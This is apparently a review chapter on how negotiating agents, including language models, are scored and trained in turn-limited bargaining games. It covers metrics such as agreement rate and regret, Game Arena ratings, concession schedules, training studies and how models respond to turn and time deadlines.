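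Total points can also rise without helping both players. Moving from the 5–4 deal to the 9–4 deal adds four points, all of which go to A. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* found that more capable models raised the pair's joint efficiency but also took more from weaker opponents. It covered more than 5,000 games between over 30 language models, including a game of dividing items. Reporting only total points would not have shown who received the gains.

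### Agreement rate rewards giving in

The *agreement rate* is the share of games that end in a deal. It is easy to calculate and seems a natural measure for a game in which players score zero if they reach the turn limit without a deal.

An agent can reach a perfect agreement rate by accepting every offer. If A opens by asking for both hats and all three balls, an agent playing B could accept on turn 2 and score 4. An agent that bargained for 8 points and failed to reach a deal in one game out of four would average 6, despite its lower agreement rate.

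*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared agents in a trading game with colored chips and private valuations. Statistical agents earned the highest surplus by making aggressive offers, which other players often rejected. Language models made concessions that other players usually accepted, so ranking by acceptance rate instead of surplus would have put them above the statistical agents.

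The agreement rate also stops separating agents once nearly all of them reach deals. Feedbagel's *TERMS-Bench*, a summary of a negotiation benchmark for language models, reports that the rate no longer separates the strongest of the 13 agents tested, though they still differed widely in how much of the available surplus they obtained.

An agent's average own points equal its agreement rate multiplied by its average score in completed deals. An agent that averages 6 points a game could be reaching a deal worth 6 every time, or a deal worth 8 in three games out of four. In the second case, the agent holds out for more and sometimes fails to reach a deal, which is the behavior a study of turn limits needs to detect.

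### Regret, and the trouble with a fixed opponent

*Regret* is the difference between what an agent scored and what the best available strategy would have scored against the same opponent. Suppose A is NegotiateBench's example program, which accepts any offer worth at least five points. B could offer it both hats and score 10. B's regret is 2 if it settles for 8 points, and 10 if it lets the turns run out.

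Calculating regret requires knowing how the opponent would have answered offers that nobody made. TERMS-Bench makes this possible by specifying the opponent's hidden type, strategy and payoffs in advance. According to Feedbagel, this lets researchers compare each agent with a reference player that has the information the agent lacks.

Low regret against one opponent may only mean that the agent suits that opponent. Every entrant in Paradigm's contest faces the same standard negotiator, so the best prompt is one that exploits that negotiator's willingness to concede. The same prompt might do badly against an opponent that concedes less.

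Luck can also strongly affect scores in a ten-game contest. The open leaderboard's top prompt has a mean score of 93.4%, and some entrants have made more than 50 attempts. When Paradigm rescored the entries to its April hackathon with a new random seed, the best scored 84.2%. One entrant appears in both lists with a prompt of 1,794 characters, scoring 87.1% on the leaderboard after 25 attempts and 75.1% in the rescoring. If the two prompts are the same, as their equal length suggests, lucky draws raised the leaderboard score considerably.

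Playing against many opponents helps, but an average then depends on who is in the pool. Suppose three invented agents divide a fixed ten points:

- Stubborn never reaches a deal with a copy of itself. It gets a 6–4 deal from Even in half their games and no deal in the rest, and it always gets 9–1 from Meek.
- Even splits 5–5 with a copy of itself and gets 6–4 from Meek.
- Meek always reaches a deal and splits 5–5 with a copy of itself.

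These are the average points for the agent in each row:

| | Against Stubborn | Against Even | Against Meek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Even | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Meek | 1 | 4 | 5 |

If every opponent counts equally, Even comes first with 4.3 points, ahead of Stubborn with 4.0 and Meek with 3.3. If two more copies of Meek are added to the pool, Stubborn rises to 6.0 and overtakes Even, which has 5.0. The ranking changes because the pool has more opponents that give everything away, even though no agent has become a better negotiator.

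### Meta-game evaluation, step by step

Li and Wellman object to equal weights because not all opponents are equally relevant. They give more weight to the opponents that a rational player would be likely to meet. To identify these opponents, they treat the choice of agent as a game, called a *meta-game*. Each player's only move is to pick an agent, and the payoff is the average number of points that agent earns.

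Their method is for learning algorithms, which can produce quite different negotiators when training starts from different random numbers. It has six steps:

1. Train each algorithm several times, using a different random seed for each run.
2. For each algorithm, draw the same number of runs at random, allowing repeats, and treat them as a single agent that picks one of those runs for each game.
3. Have every pair of agents play, with random seats, and enter their average points in a table.
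4. Find a *Nash equilibrium* of the table. This is a mix of agents from which neither player could gain by switching to a different agent.
5. Calculate each agent's regret when its opponent comes from that mix.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 many times, reusing the results of games already played, and report how much the scores vary.

The invented table has one equilibrium, in which both players pick Even. Against Even, Even earns 5 points, Meek earns 4 and Stubborn earns 3, so their regrets are 0, 1 and 2. Adding copies of Meek doesn't change the equilibrium or these regrets, because Even does better than Meek against every opponent, so no rational player would pick Meek.

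The repetition in step 6 is a form of *bootstrapping*, which estimates uncertainty by resampling data already collected. Suppose Stubborn was trained three times, and one run learned to accept even splits. Some draws would include that run twice and others would leave it out, so Stubborn's regret would vary widely, a sign that its rank depended on one training run.

A payoff table may have several equilibria, and an agent's regret can depend on which one is used. Li and Wellman use the maximum-entropy equilibrium, which spreads probability as evenly as possible over the agents, because it rewards agents that can handle a wide range of rational opponents.

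The method still depends on which agents the researcher includes. The agent Even has zero regret only because neither of the others does better against it than Even does against itself. If a new agent averaged six points against Even, the equilibrium would no longer hold.

Real opponents may also be far from rational, as the price and money negotiations in the GLEE competition showed. When researchers have reason to expect opponents with a particular flaw, Li and Wellman recommend measuring regret against opponents that have it. For an agent that will negotiate with people, a realistic sample of human behavior would probably be a better guide than an equilibrium among programs.

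The approach can be applied to language models as well as trained networks. Smithline and colleagues do this by treating each model as a rule that turns a description of the game into a negotiating strategy.

### Game Arena's bargaining results

Kaggle Game Arena has the largest published ranking of language models at this game. For Bargaining, Plomecka and colleagues use an Elo scale, as in chess. The Arena's leaderboard for Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, instead lists an "Equilibrium Rating" (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*).

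The study reports 28,326 bargaining games between 39 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Games were scheduled in pairs, with the two models swapping seats for the second game. The games averaged 3.9 turns per side and cost $15,892 in total model fees, about 56 cents each. Of the 741 possible pairs of models, 715 met at least once. Most of the models were still active in November 2026, and six had been retired in early October.

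Game Arena stops scheduling games between two models once the results show with enough confidence which is stronger. In Bargaining, this cut the number of games by 50.5% compared with a full schedule for the pairs that played each other. This was the smallest reduction among the ten games in the suite, because the models were harder to tell apart.

The ratings come from a *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each model one strength and predicts results from the difference between strengths. A lead of 100 Elo points means an expected score of 64%, where a win counts as one and a draw as half. The lowest-rated model has a rating of zero. These are the top six models and four others:

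| Rank | Model | Rating | 95% interval | Tokens per turn | Cost per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 316.9 | 303 to 331 | 32,190 | 31.5¢ |
| 2 | GPT-5.5 | 274.2 | 266 to 282 | 8,827 | 24.5¢ |
| 3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 252.3 | 243 to 263 | 2,432 | 5.6¢ |
| 4 | GPT-6 Astra | 245.5 | 235 to 256 | 2,213 | 6.4¢ |
| 5 | Gemini 4 Argon | 243.5 | 234 to 254 | 5,895 | 5.2¢ |
| 6 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 242.9 | 234 to 252 | 2,237 | 1.3¢ |
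| 12 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 217.7 | 208 to 226 | 3,466 | 5.8¢ |
| 26 | Grok 4.7 | 163.1 | 150 to 175 | 66,254 | 38.7¢ |
| 30 | Claude Opus 5 | 152.3 | 141 to 164 | 2,302 | 3.4¢ |
| 39 | GPT-5.4 mini | 0.0 | −38 to 39 | 11,497 | 4.9¢ |

Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over GPT-5.5 is statistically clear but small: its expected score against GPT-5.5 is 56%. The next four models are too close to rank with confidence. Generating more text, most of it presumably reasoning, doesn't reliably improve a model's results. Grok 4.7 generated about twice as many tokens per turn as Gemini 4 Carbon and finished 26th. Claude Sonnet 5.5 finished sixth at about a twenty-fifth of Gemini 4 Carbon's cost.

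The models' bargaining ratings span 317 points, compared with 1,648 in chess. The top model's expected score against the bottom one is 86% in bargaining and well over 99% in chess. Without GPT-5.4 mini, the bargaining range shrinks to 242 points.

Models can differ in negotiating skill and still have bargaining ratings within a narrow range. If the values they draw decide many games, even a much better negotiator will win only slightly more often. One of Plomecka and colleagues' checks supports this explanation. When they treated each pair of seat-swapped games as a unit, the uncertainty in the ratings fell by about 12%, as one would expect if a model that did well from one seat tended to do badly from the other.

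A model's strength at other games is a poor guide to its strength at Bargaining. Claude Opus 5, for example, ranks eighth across the whole suite but 30th at Bargaining. Plomecka and colleagues compare it with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had almost the same overall rating when the suite covered 23 models. Opus 5 was much stronger at most of the board games, but at Bargaining Sol won 8 games, lost 2 and drew 12, and used about twice as many reasoning tokens per turn.

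Those 22 games are weak evidence by themselves. If two equally strong players had ten decisive games, one of them would win at least eight about 11% of the time. The ratings are more convincing because they include games against dozens of other opponents and put Sol 65 points ahead.

The ratings also depend on the *harness*, the software that turns the game state into a prompt and reads the model's answer. Between the 23-model and 39-model releases, Game Arena re-evaluated eight models with an updated harness. Their ratings across the suite rose by 21 to 101 points, while those of the 15 unchanged entries moved by at most 27. Plomecka and colleagues don't give a separate figure for Bargaining, but a 100-point gain there would move a model from the bottom quarter of the table into the top half.

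Plomecka and colleagues also asked game researchers and enthusiasts to rate what each game demands, on a scale from 0 to 5. The seven who rated Bargaining gave it 4.1 for both reasoning about hidden information and reasoning about other players. They gave it only 2.1 for planning and 1.1 for language, even though the players can chat. Backward induction from the turn limit would count as planning, so the raters evidently thought a model could do well without much of it.

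### When points become wins, draws and losses

To calculate ratings, Game Arena reduces each bargaining game to a win (1 point), a draw (0.5) or a loss (0). Plomecka and colleagues classify Bargaining as general-sum, but the two players' rating scores always add up to one, so one player can score higher only if the other scores lower, as in chess.

The rule for turning two point scores into a winner is not stated. What follows assumes that the higher score wins and equal scores draw, which is a plausible inference. Each record comes from a single game, so the winner can't be decided by comparing two models that held the same values in different games. The check on seat-swapped games also fits this rule, since a model with better values would often outscore its opponent.

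Under this rule, a 6–10 deal is a loss for A, even though A gets six points. If A refuses and the turns run out, both players score zero and A gets a draw. The forced-zero ending therefore no longer deters a player who is behind, because a draw is better than a loss.

In the worked deal, none of the 24 splits gives A and B equal scores, so every agreement has a loser who would have done better by refusing. If both players could see all the values and cared only about their ratings, they would never agree, and up to 16 points would go to waste.

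Hidden values soften this, because a player can't be sure who is ahead. Suppose B offers A both hats, worth six points to A, and A still considers all 14 of B's possible lists equally likely. B's share would be worth more than six points under seven of the lists, exactly six under three, and less under four. Accepting gives A an expected result of 0.39, compared with 0.5 for no deal, so A should reject the offer, even though it would then score zero points. If B adds a ball, A's expected result from accepting rises to 0.64, and A should accept.

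The last effective offer also loses much of its power. If A offers only the book on turn 9, a player who cares about points should still accept. But B can work out, from the nine lists A might have, that accepting would probably leave it with fewer points than A. B's expected result is 0.17 if it accepts and 0.5 if it refuses. Backward induction still works, but because the final reply has changed, the reasoning for every earlier turn changes too.

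A player might even prefer a deal that gives both sides fewer points. Player A loses with a 7–8 split and wins with a 5–4 split, so the second deal would be better for A's rating, even though A scores two points fewer and B scores four fewer.

Swapping seats doesn't solve the problem. If two models reach the 6–10 deal in both games, each wins once and they score 32 points between them, but the effect on their ratings is the same as if they had never agreed, drawing both games and scoring nothing.

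Stubborn ranks highest of the three invented agents under this scoring. It wins half its games against Even and draws the rest, for a score of 75%, and it beats Meek every time. But it had the highest regret in the meta-game because it fails to close so many deals. Meek reaches agreement in every game but loses to both other agents.

How much this affects play depends on what the models are told. Kaggle's *Create an LLM Harness*, a guide to writing game prompts, recommends giving the model the rules, the current state, the moves so far, its identity and the format for its answer. It warns against strategy advice but allows a statement of how to win. The guide doesn't include the Bargaining prompt, so we can't tell from it whether a model is told that its result depends on outscoring the opponent.

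If the prompt mentions only points, a model has no reason to prefer zero to a deal that gives it fewer points than its opponent. A model that accepts the 7–8 deal as A has followed its instructions sensibly, but the rating counts the result as a loss. If the prompt explains that the rating compares the two sides' scores, refusing such deals near the turn limit may be good strategy. In either case, training a model to raise its rating would teach it to refuse deals that benefit both sides.

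The 12 draws between Opus 5 and Sol could be equal splits, failed negotiations or some of each, and these would imply very different things about the two models. The average of 3.9 turns per side could likewise come from games that mostly end at about the same point, or from quick deals mixed with games that run to the limit.

Adding up each model's points over the two seat-swapped games before choosing a winner would remove some of the luck in the draw, but a model could still avoid defeat by refusing to agree in both games. Scoring models on their points instead of wins would restore the penalty for failing to agree. Game Arena could use average points from the games it has already run to build a payoff table like Li and Wellman's. It could also publish the agreement rate and the turn on which each deal was made.

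## How programmed and trained agents use the limit

A person who notices that few turns remain can decide on the spot whether to hold firm or give way, but the designer of a negotiating agent has to plan for that choice in advance, by writing a rule or choosing what training will reward.

### Writing the timing as a formula

Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Negotiation decision functions for autonomous agents*, modelled two software agents negotiating over a service that one provides to the other. Their tactics include a *concession schedule*, a rule stating how much an agent will settle for at each point in the available time:

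α(*t*) = κ + (1 − κ) × (*t* / *t*max)^(1/β)

Here *t* is the current time and *t*max is the deadline. The agent's concession, α, runs from 0 (the best outcome it could ask for) to 1 (the worst it will accept). κ sets how much it concedes in its first offer, and β, in the exponent, sets the timing. The agent concedes late if β is below one and early if it is above one.

Suppose an agent in a ten-turn game starts by asking for all 10 points and will never accept fewer than 5. With κ = 0, its target on turn *t* is 10 − 5 × (*t*/10)^(1/β).

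| Turn | Early conceder (β = 5) | Steady (β = 1) | Late conceder (β = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 6.1 | 8.5 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 7.5 | 9.8 |
| 7 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 9.2 |
| 9 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

We can apply these schedules to the worked deal, where a book, a hat and a ball are worth 1, 3 and 1 to A, and 4, 0 and 2 to B. Each agent accepts any offer that meets its current target. Otherwise, it asks for the share worth least to it that still meets the target. If two shares are worth the same to it, we assume it happens to pick the one that is better for the other player.

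| A | B | A scores | B scores | Accepted on turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Early | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| Early | Late | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| Late | Early | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| Late | Late | 8 | 6 | 10 |

Against an agent that concedes early, A scores one point more by conceding late, and B scores two more. When both concede late, A spends the first eight turns asking for everything, while B asks for the book and all three balls. On turn 9, A's target has fallen to just over 7 points, so it asks for 8 and gives up the book and a ball. B accepts on the last turn.

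That deal depended on luck, because A could have given up two balls instead and lost the same number of points. B would have refused that offer, which was worth 4 points to B when its minimum is 5, and both would have scored zero. The schedule sets how many points A gives up, but not which items. B's repeated demand was a strong hint about which items to offer, because it suggests that hats are worthless to B. Four lists of values fit this. The book and a ball meet B's minimum under three of them, and two balls under only one.

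The formula also does not depend on who makes the last effective offer. A concedes most sharply on turn 9, when its position is strongest by backward induction. B's schedule suits B's position better, because B has to decide on turn 10 whether to accept, but a minimum of 5 is still too high when B gets zero without a deal.

Programs therefore need a separate rule for accepting offers. Research on these rules grew partly out of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, in which programs bargain over several issues at once. *Effective Acceptance Conditions in Real-time Automated Negotiation* tested a range of acceptance rules with many bidding strategies and scenarios, and its new rules outperformed the existing ones. When an agent accepts can therefore matter even if its offers stay the same. Deciding when to accept is harder in real time than in a turn-limited game, because an agent can't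 be sure whether the other side will have time for another offer.

### What programming contests rewarded

An entry in Hola's 2018 contest, described in *Application for Hola haggling challenge*, guesses the opponent's values and proposes a split that suits both sides. It also has an "auto-surrender" rule, which accepts any final offer worth more than nothing. According to its description, surrendering lowers the score in a contest between two programs but raises the average score when ten or more compete.

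A likely reason is that when only two programs compete, as with win-or-lose scoring, a player that is behind gains by refusing a deal. In a large field, the opponent is only one of many rivals, and the points from a poor deal help against all the others.

The technology company Outbrain adapted Hola's game for its own developers. According to Outbrain's *CodinGame Story One* (2018), each negotiation allowed nine offers, and both sides scored zero if they failed to agree. In the final tournament, 91 players' programs played 164 million negotiations and made 1.14 billion decisions to accept or counter. That is about seven decisions per negotiation, so the average game used most of its turns. Failed games raise this average because they lasted longest.

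A team won by entering one program that played to win and several helpers that gave it points and blocked its rivals. The programs recognised each other through a handshake calculated from the game's parameters. For most of the two-week practice period, the team kept its main program in third place or lower, then turned its ordinary-looking programs into helpers in the final hour. Blocking was easy because a game that reaches the turn limit without a deal scores zero, so a helper could leave its opponent with nothing by refusing every offer.

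*NegotiateBench* adds a learning step between sessions. The negotiating program can't store anything, but the language model that wrote it can rewrite it. The model receives its previous program, the latest leaderboard and sample games against the top-ranked model. The samples include the opponent's values, which were hidden during play, so the model can check which trades its program missed and whether it refused an offer it should have taken.

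The instructions encourage low-ranked models to rethink the whole algorithm. But all the samples come from games against the leader, so a model may write a program that exploits patterns in the leader's play. Such a program would help less against other opponents, and it could stop working once the leader's program changed.

### Early trained agents: Lewis and Cao

A trained agent's score is also hard to interpret, because it can improve when the agent finds better trades, holds out longer, or learns the weaknesses of its training partner. Only a test against a different partner can rule out the last explanation.

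Lewis and colleagues first trained a neural network to imitate the human negotiations they had collected. They then had a copy negotiate against the original, and trained the copy to produce messages that led to high scores more often. They kept the original fixed because when both networks learned, their language drifted away from English.

The agent could also look ahead during a game. It drafted several possible messages, simulated how the conversation might continue after each, and sent the one with the highest average score. In these games, players could give up without a deal only after ten turns.

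| Agent | Opponent | Agent's average score | Opponent's average score | Agreement rate | Agent's score in completed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | People | 4.7 | 5.8 | 77% | 6.2 |
| Trained, with look-ahead | Imitation agent | 8.3 | 4.2 | 94% | 8.8 |
| Trained, with look-ahead | People | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57% | 8.0 |

The improved agent scored almost twice as many points as its training partner and nearly always reached a deal with it. Against people, it did slightly worse overall than the agent that only imitated. Its completed deals were much better, but more than 40% of its games ended without a deal. Conversations with people also grew longer, from 5.3 turns on average to 7.2.

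The agent had learned some bargaining skill, since 82% of its deals with people were efficient, compared with 66% for the imitation agent. But it had also learned to keep pressing a partner that usually gave in. People were more willing than that partner to end up with nothing, and the points the agent lost when no deal was reached cancelled out its gains.

Cao and colleagues studied a different effect of the reward. They compared the agents that maximised the pair's combined points, called *prosocial*, with selfish agents that maximised only their own. The agents could see each other's proposals, exchange symbols, do both or do neither. Under the random limit of 4 to 10 turns, the pairs achieved these shares of the best possible combined score:

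| Agents | Neither | Proposals | Symbols | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 77% | 87% | 75% | 87% |
| Prosocial | 95% | 93% | 99% | 92% |

Prosocial pairs did better when they could exchange symbols than when they couldn't communicate. Selfish pairs didn't, which suggests that their symbols carried no useful information. A selfish agent has little reason to reveal its values truthfully, so its partner gains little by paying attention. Proposals were more useful than symbols to selfish agents, probably because bluffing is riskier in a binding offer.

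The prosocial agents' high scores are weak evidence of how they would handle a deadline against an opponent. Neither agent in such a pair loses anything when the other gets the better share, so neither has a reason to wait for the last effective offer and exploit it.

### Searching ahead under hidden values

To build agents that could negotiate with people without learning from human games, Li and colleagues trained each agent against a growing population of strategies. The method, called *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), starts with one simple strategy for each player. It estimates how the current strategies score against each other, chooses a mix of them as the opponent, and trains a new strategy to do well against that mix. The new strategy joins the population and the cycle repeats. The agent is therefore trained against many styles of play, whereas Lewis and colleagues' agent was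 trained against one.

During a game, the agent also uses *tree search*, which means simulating possible continuations before choosing a move. On each of its turns, it does the following:

1. A neural network generates a guess at the opponent's hidden values.
2. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the opponent is following each strategy in the population, and the agent samples one.
3. The agent simulates the game from that point. When a simulation reaches an unexplored position, a second network estimates the final score.
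4. After many simulations, the agent makes the move that they tried most often.

Near the end of a game, the simulations can reach the turn limit. The search can then find that a counteroffer on turn 10 scores zero, without a designer writing a rule for it.

Li and colleagues tested how much the guesses in the first step mattered by comparing their network with methods that guessed at random, calculated the exact probabilities or cheated by looking at the true values. At first, the network was about as useful as random guessing, but with training it came close to the exact and cheating methods. Search itself also helped: against the strongest of three test opponents, an agent without search did worse after 20,000 training games than even search with random guesses.

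Some of the agents also had a different goal, the *Nash bargaining solution*, which is the outcome with the highest product of the two players' gains over having no deal. In this game, that is the deal with the highest Nash welfare. Two agents judged the results of their simulations by this product instead of by their own points.

Li and colleagues then paid people for each point they earned in games with a limit of ten moves. Between them, 129 people played 547 games against five agents:

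| Agent | Agent's average score | People's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by self-play, no search | 6.50 | 5.86 |
| Competitive 1 | 5.49 | 5.14 |
| Competitive 2 | 5.54 | 6.00 |
| Cooperative | 6.17 | 6.71 |
| Fair | 5.98 | 7.39 |

In a separate set of 483 games, people playing each other averaged 6.93 points. None of the agents averaged that much against people. The cooperative and fair agents used the product of scores in their search. Pairs that included the fair agent averaged 6.69 points per player, and chance could explain the difference from the human average.

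The two competitive agents had the highest scores against other trained agents but the lowest against people. This looks like a milder form of Lewis and colleagues' result. The agent without search earned the most, partly at people's expense.

Averaged over the five agents, players scored about 0.9 points less in games with an agent than in games between people. About 4% of games with an agent ended without a deal, compared with 0.2% of games between people, but these extra failures account for only about a quarter of the difference in scores. Most of the gap came from completed deals that were worth less to the pair. Agents built to handle hidden values were still worse than people at finding good trades with a human partner.

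### How solvers treat the game

A *solver* instead looks for an equilibrium of the game itself. To do this, it has to represent which positions each player can't tell apart. At the start of the worked deal, A could be in any of 14 positions, one for each list of values B might have. Since A can't tell them apart, it must choose the same move in all of them. Game theorists call such a group of positions an *information set*.

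In the game that Konicki and colleagues study, each player's outside option is either high or low, which gives four combinations. If player 1 stays silent, player 2 knows only its own level, so it has two information sets with two combinations in each. If player 1 reveals its level, each set splits in two, and player 2 knows which combination it faces.

A game tree containing every offer, list of values and outside option would be far too large to solve, so Konicki and colleagues build a smaller one. Each branch stands for a trained policy (a neural network that can choose many moves) rather than a single offer. Their method, *tree-exploiting PSRO*, repeatedly solves this smaller game and trains new policies in response to the solution. It adds them at only some of the information sets, because adding them everywhere would make the tree grow exponentially.

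The method still has to select a solution to train against, because bargaining games usually have many. Suppose A can see B's values and is about to make the last effective offer. If B plans to refuse anything below 8 points, A does best to offer 8 and keep 7. If B plans to refuse anything below 6, A does best to offer 6 and keep 8. In both cases neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so both are Nash equilibria, but they depend on threats that B would not carry out on turn 10.

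*Subgame perfect equilibrium* rules out empty threats by requiring sensible play even in parts of the game that the players never expect to reach. Konicki and colleagues found that their method approached equilibrium faster when it trained new policies against subgame perfect equilibria than against ordinary Nash equilibria. This result is plausible in bargaining because a policy trained against empty threats would learn to give in to them.

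Hidden values are another source of multiple equilibria. Suppose A expects B to open by asking for the book, whatever B's values are, but B asks only for hats. Bayes' rule doesn't determine what A should now believe, because A had given this offer zero probability. A might conclude that B values hats highly, or that B is bluffing. Each belief makes a different reply sensible, and what B expects A to believe affects whether the offer was worth making.

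*Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* restricts these beliefs by ranking the possible histories of a game from most to least plausible. After a surprise, a player may assign probability only to the most plausible histories that fit what it has seen. The ranking also has to agree with the players' strategies, so a player can't treat an opponent's move as normal at one point and impossible at another if the opponent can't tell the two points apart. Several rankings may still be possible, so the restriction narrows the set of equilibria without reducing it to one.

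The paper's solver adapts *counterfactual regret minimisation*, a method used for poker. It plays the game against itself many times. At each information set, it tracks how much better the other moves would have done (their regret) and shifts towards the moves with the most regret. The paper's version also updates the players' beliefs and keeps them consistent.

The proof that it reaches an equilibrium covers only two-player zero-sum games, and the evidence for bargaining is experimental. For researchers studying turn limits, an equilibrium is mainly useful as a reference point that accounts for hidden values.

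### Training a language model on the item game

In *Iterative Policy Optimization*, the trained agent is Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model, and its partner is an untrained copy of the same model. In each training cycle, a second model first learns from past conversations to predict how many points a message will eventually lead to. Reinforcement learning then makes the agent more likely to write messages with high predicted scores. The cycle runs four times, with 400 new conversations each time.

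Conversations stop after ten turns, and each turn of delay reduces a deal's value by 10%. The agent's average discounted score on deals it had not seen in training rose from 0.52 to 0.70, while the best other method reached 0.60. A score of 1 means getting half the pool's value without delay. On the training deals, the agreement rate rose from 81% to 87%.

The agent was not simply settling faster to avoid the discount, because its undiscounted scores rose as well. To see what had changed, the researchers had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, examine 300 pairs of conversations about the same deals from before and after training:

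| Behaviour of the trained agent | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals its values for items | 71% | 57% |
| Uses information the partner has given | 83% | 91% |
| Trades one type of item for another | 72% | 80% |
| Claims every item of the type it values most | 49% | 61% |

In one of these deals, the pool has three books, one hat and two balls. The agent values each book and ball at 2, and the partner values the hat at 6 and each ball at 2. Before training, the two quickly tell each other what they want, but then repeat their calculations, confuse whose share is whose and run out of turns. After training, the agent asks what the partner wants, then proposes to keep the books and one ball. The partner accepts this efficient deal, and each scores 8.

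Training clearly taught better trades here and the simpler skill of closing a deal that both sides already want. It probably taught little about the turn limit, because the prompt explains how to propose and accept but doesn't mention the ten-turn cap, and the discount penalizes waiting. An agent trained this way has little reason to learn who makes the last effective offer.

The test also does not show how much the agent depends on its partner, because it used new deals but kept the same untrained model as the partner. Asking for the partner's preferences while hiding one's own works well if the partner answers honestly, as it does in the example. The agent might lose much of its advantage against an opponent that hides or misstates its values.

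The score of a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, rose from 0.12 to 0.38, but a simpler method that ignored how a message affects later turns reached 0.39. Most of that model's improvement may have come from learning to complete a negotiation at all.

### Holding out and closing deals in price negotiations

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) trained models to negotiate the price of a single item. The buyer has a hidden maximum price, the seller has a hidden minimum, and they have ten rounds to agree. In about a third of the cases, the seller's minimum is above the buyer's maximum, so the right result is no deal. Because the agents negotiate only over price, they can't gain by trading one item for another, which makes changes in toughness easier to see.

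Two Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, were trained in two stages. They first imitated negotiations that a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, had played against itself. They were then trained with reinforcement learning against one fixed opponent, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The final tests also included o3-mini, an OpenAI model they had not faced in training.

Imitation made the models much tougher bargainers. When the smaller model was the buyer against GPT-4.1, its share of the available gain in completed deals rose from 22% to 41%. Against o3-mini, its share rose from 11% to 36%, so what the models had learned also worked on an unfamiliar opponent. It also worked on cheap items, where the two sides' limits are usually closer together. For the cheapest fifth of items, the smaller model's share against o3-mini rose from 2% to 32%.

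The larger model, however, earned less as a seller after imitation training, because its tougher bargaining led to fewer deals. Its agreement rate with GPT-4.1 fell from 97% to 49% in cases where a deal could have benefited both sides. Before training, it took 39% of the gain in completed deals, or about 38% on average when failed negotiations are included. After training, it took at most 68% in completed deals at any price level, or at most 34% when failures are included.

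Reinforcement learning reversed the change. The larger model's agreement rate as a seller rose to 99%, and its share of the gain fell back to 40%. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which gives a model no points for the outcome when it walks away, even when it should. Accepting a deal at a loss also earns zero for the outcome, so the model doesn't learn from the reward to distinguish the two. The smaller model, selling to o3-mini, made deals in 0.25% of the hopeless cases after imitation and in 6.5% after reinforcement learning.

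This explanation fits the larger seller well but the smaller buyer less well. Reinforcement learning cut that buyer's share of the gain against GPT-4.1 from 41% to 20% without raising its agreement rate. A reward for closing deals should not have favoured that change. A model could also earn much of the reward by making correctly formatted moves and consistent offers, even while bargaining badly.

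The length of the conversations may have added to the pressure to settle. Each round took about 1,100 tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, so a ten-round negotiation could approach the training limit of about 16,000. The software ended any conversation that exceeded this limit and gave it a reward of zero. The model learned almost nothing directly from these conversations, but reinforcement learning scored each attempt relative to seven others at the same negotiation, so a zero for a long attempt raised the relative scores of the shorter ones.

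The final models showed little sign of having learned to exploit GPT-4.1. As a seller, the larger one took 40% of the gain against GPT-4.1 and 38% against o3-mini, both close to its figures before training. In the item game, a reward for closing a deal would do less harm on the last turn, because any positive score beats no deal. Earlier in the game, it could still train an agent to accept an offer on turn 4 that it could have improved by turn 9.

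## How language models negotiate as turns run out

Language models nearly always reach a deal before a turn limit, but they do much worse when the limit is set in seconds. There is little evidence that they use the bargaining power that comes with making the last effective offer. They also miss trades that would benefit both sides, even when they know what the other side wants. An agent can be good at one of these tasks and bad at the others.

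### One negotiation, limited by turns or by seconds

Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had pairs of language models play a hiring manager and a job candidate. The two had to agree on seven issues, including salary, start date and vacation, and each could see only its own table of points. On salary, one side loses whatever the other gains. But moving the start date from October to August gives the manager 4,000 points and takes 1,200 from the candidate, while ten days of vacation gives the candidate 4,000 and takes 1,200 from the manager. If they make both changes, each gains 2,800 points.

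In one version, each negotiation had a fixed limit of five to nine turns. Both agents were the chat version of GPT-5.1, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT in November 2025. At every limit, they reached a deal in 98 to 100% of negotiations. In all five failures, one agent walked away before the turns ran out.

In another version, the agents had a time limit of 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Each message used up time at the pace of ordinary speech, 150 words per minute, and the agents knew this. They reached a deal in 4% of 300 negotiations when they learned the total time only at the start, and in 32% when each message also came with the number of seconds left.

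Pairs with a time limit closed 4% of their deals and exchanged 6.7 messages on average. The same model closed 99% of its deals when it had only five turns, so the timed pairs had enough messages to reach a deal. The turn limit must therefore have made the agents settle sooner. An agent can count turns in the transcript, which doesn't show how many seconds have passed.

Knowing how much time was left affected what the agents accepted more than what they offered. The combined value of their last offers hardly changed, but the odds that they accepted an offer of a given value under a given deadline were about six times higher.

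Agents also lost less by failing to agree than they did in the item game, because either one could walk away and take an outside option worth 4,500 points. The last offers were worth about 19,500 points to the pair, so two agents that took their outside options would lose a little over half of that. With a forced-zero ending they would lose all of it, which should give them a stronger incentive to reach a deal. The near-perfect results under turn limits are therefore probably not due to the risk of getting nothing.

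### Reminders, countdowns and self-timing

The agents might have failed because they couldn't estimate the time, or because they no longer considered a deadline mentioned once at the start. Sehgal and colleagues tried several prompts to find out.

One added a line to every message saying that the deadline was approaching and that the agent should act with urgency. The line gave no times, yet it produced more deals than the countdown. Because it was in every message, the agents can't have used it to judge when to hurry, and were following an instruction to hurry throughout. That helps an agent reach a deal, but it could also lead the agent to accept an early offer that it could have improved by waiting.

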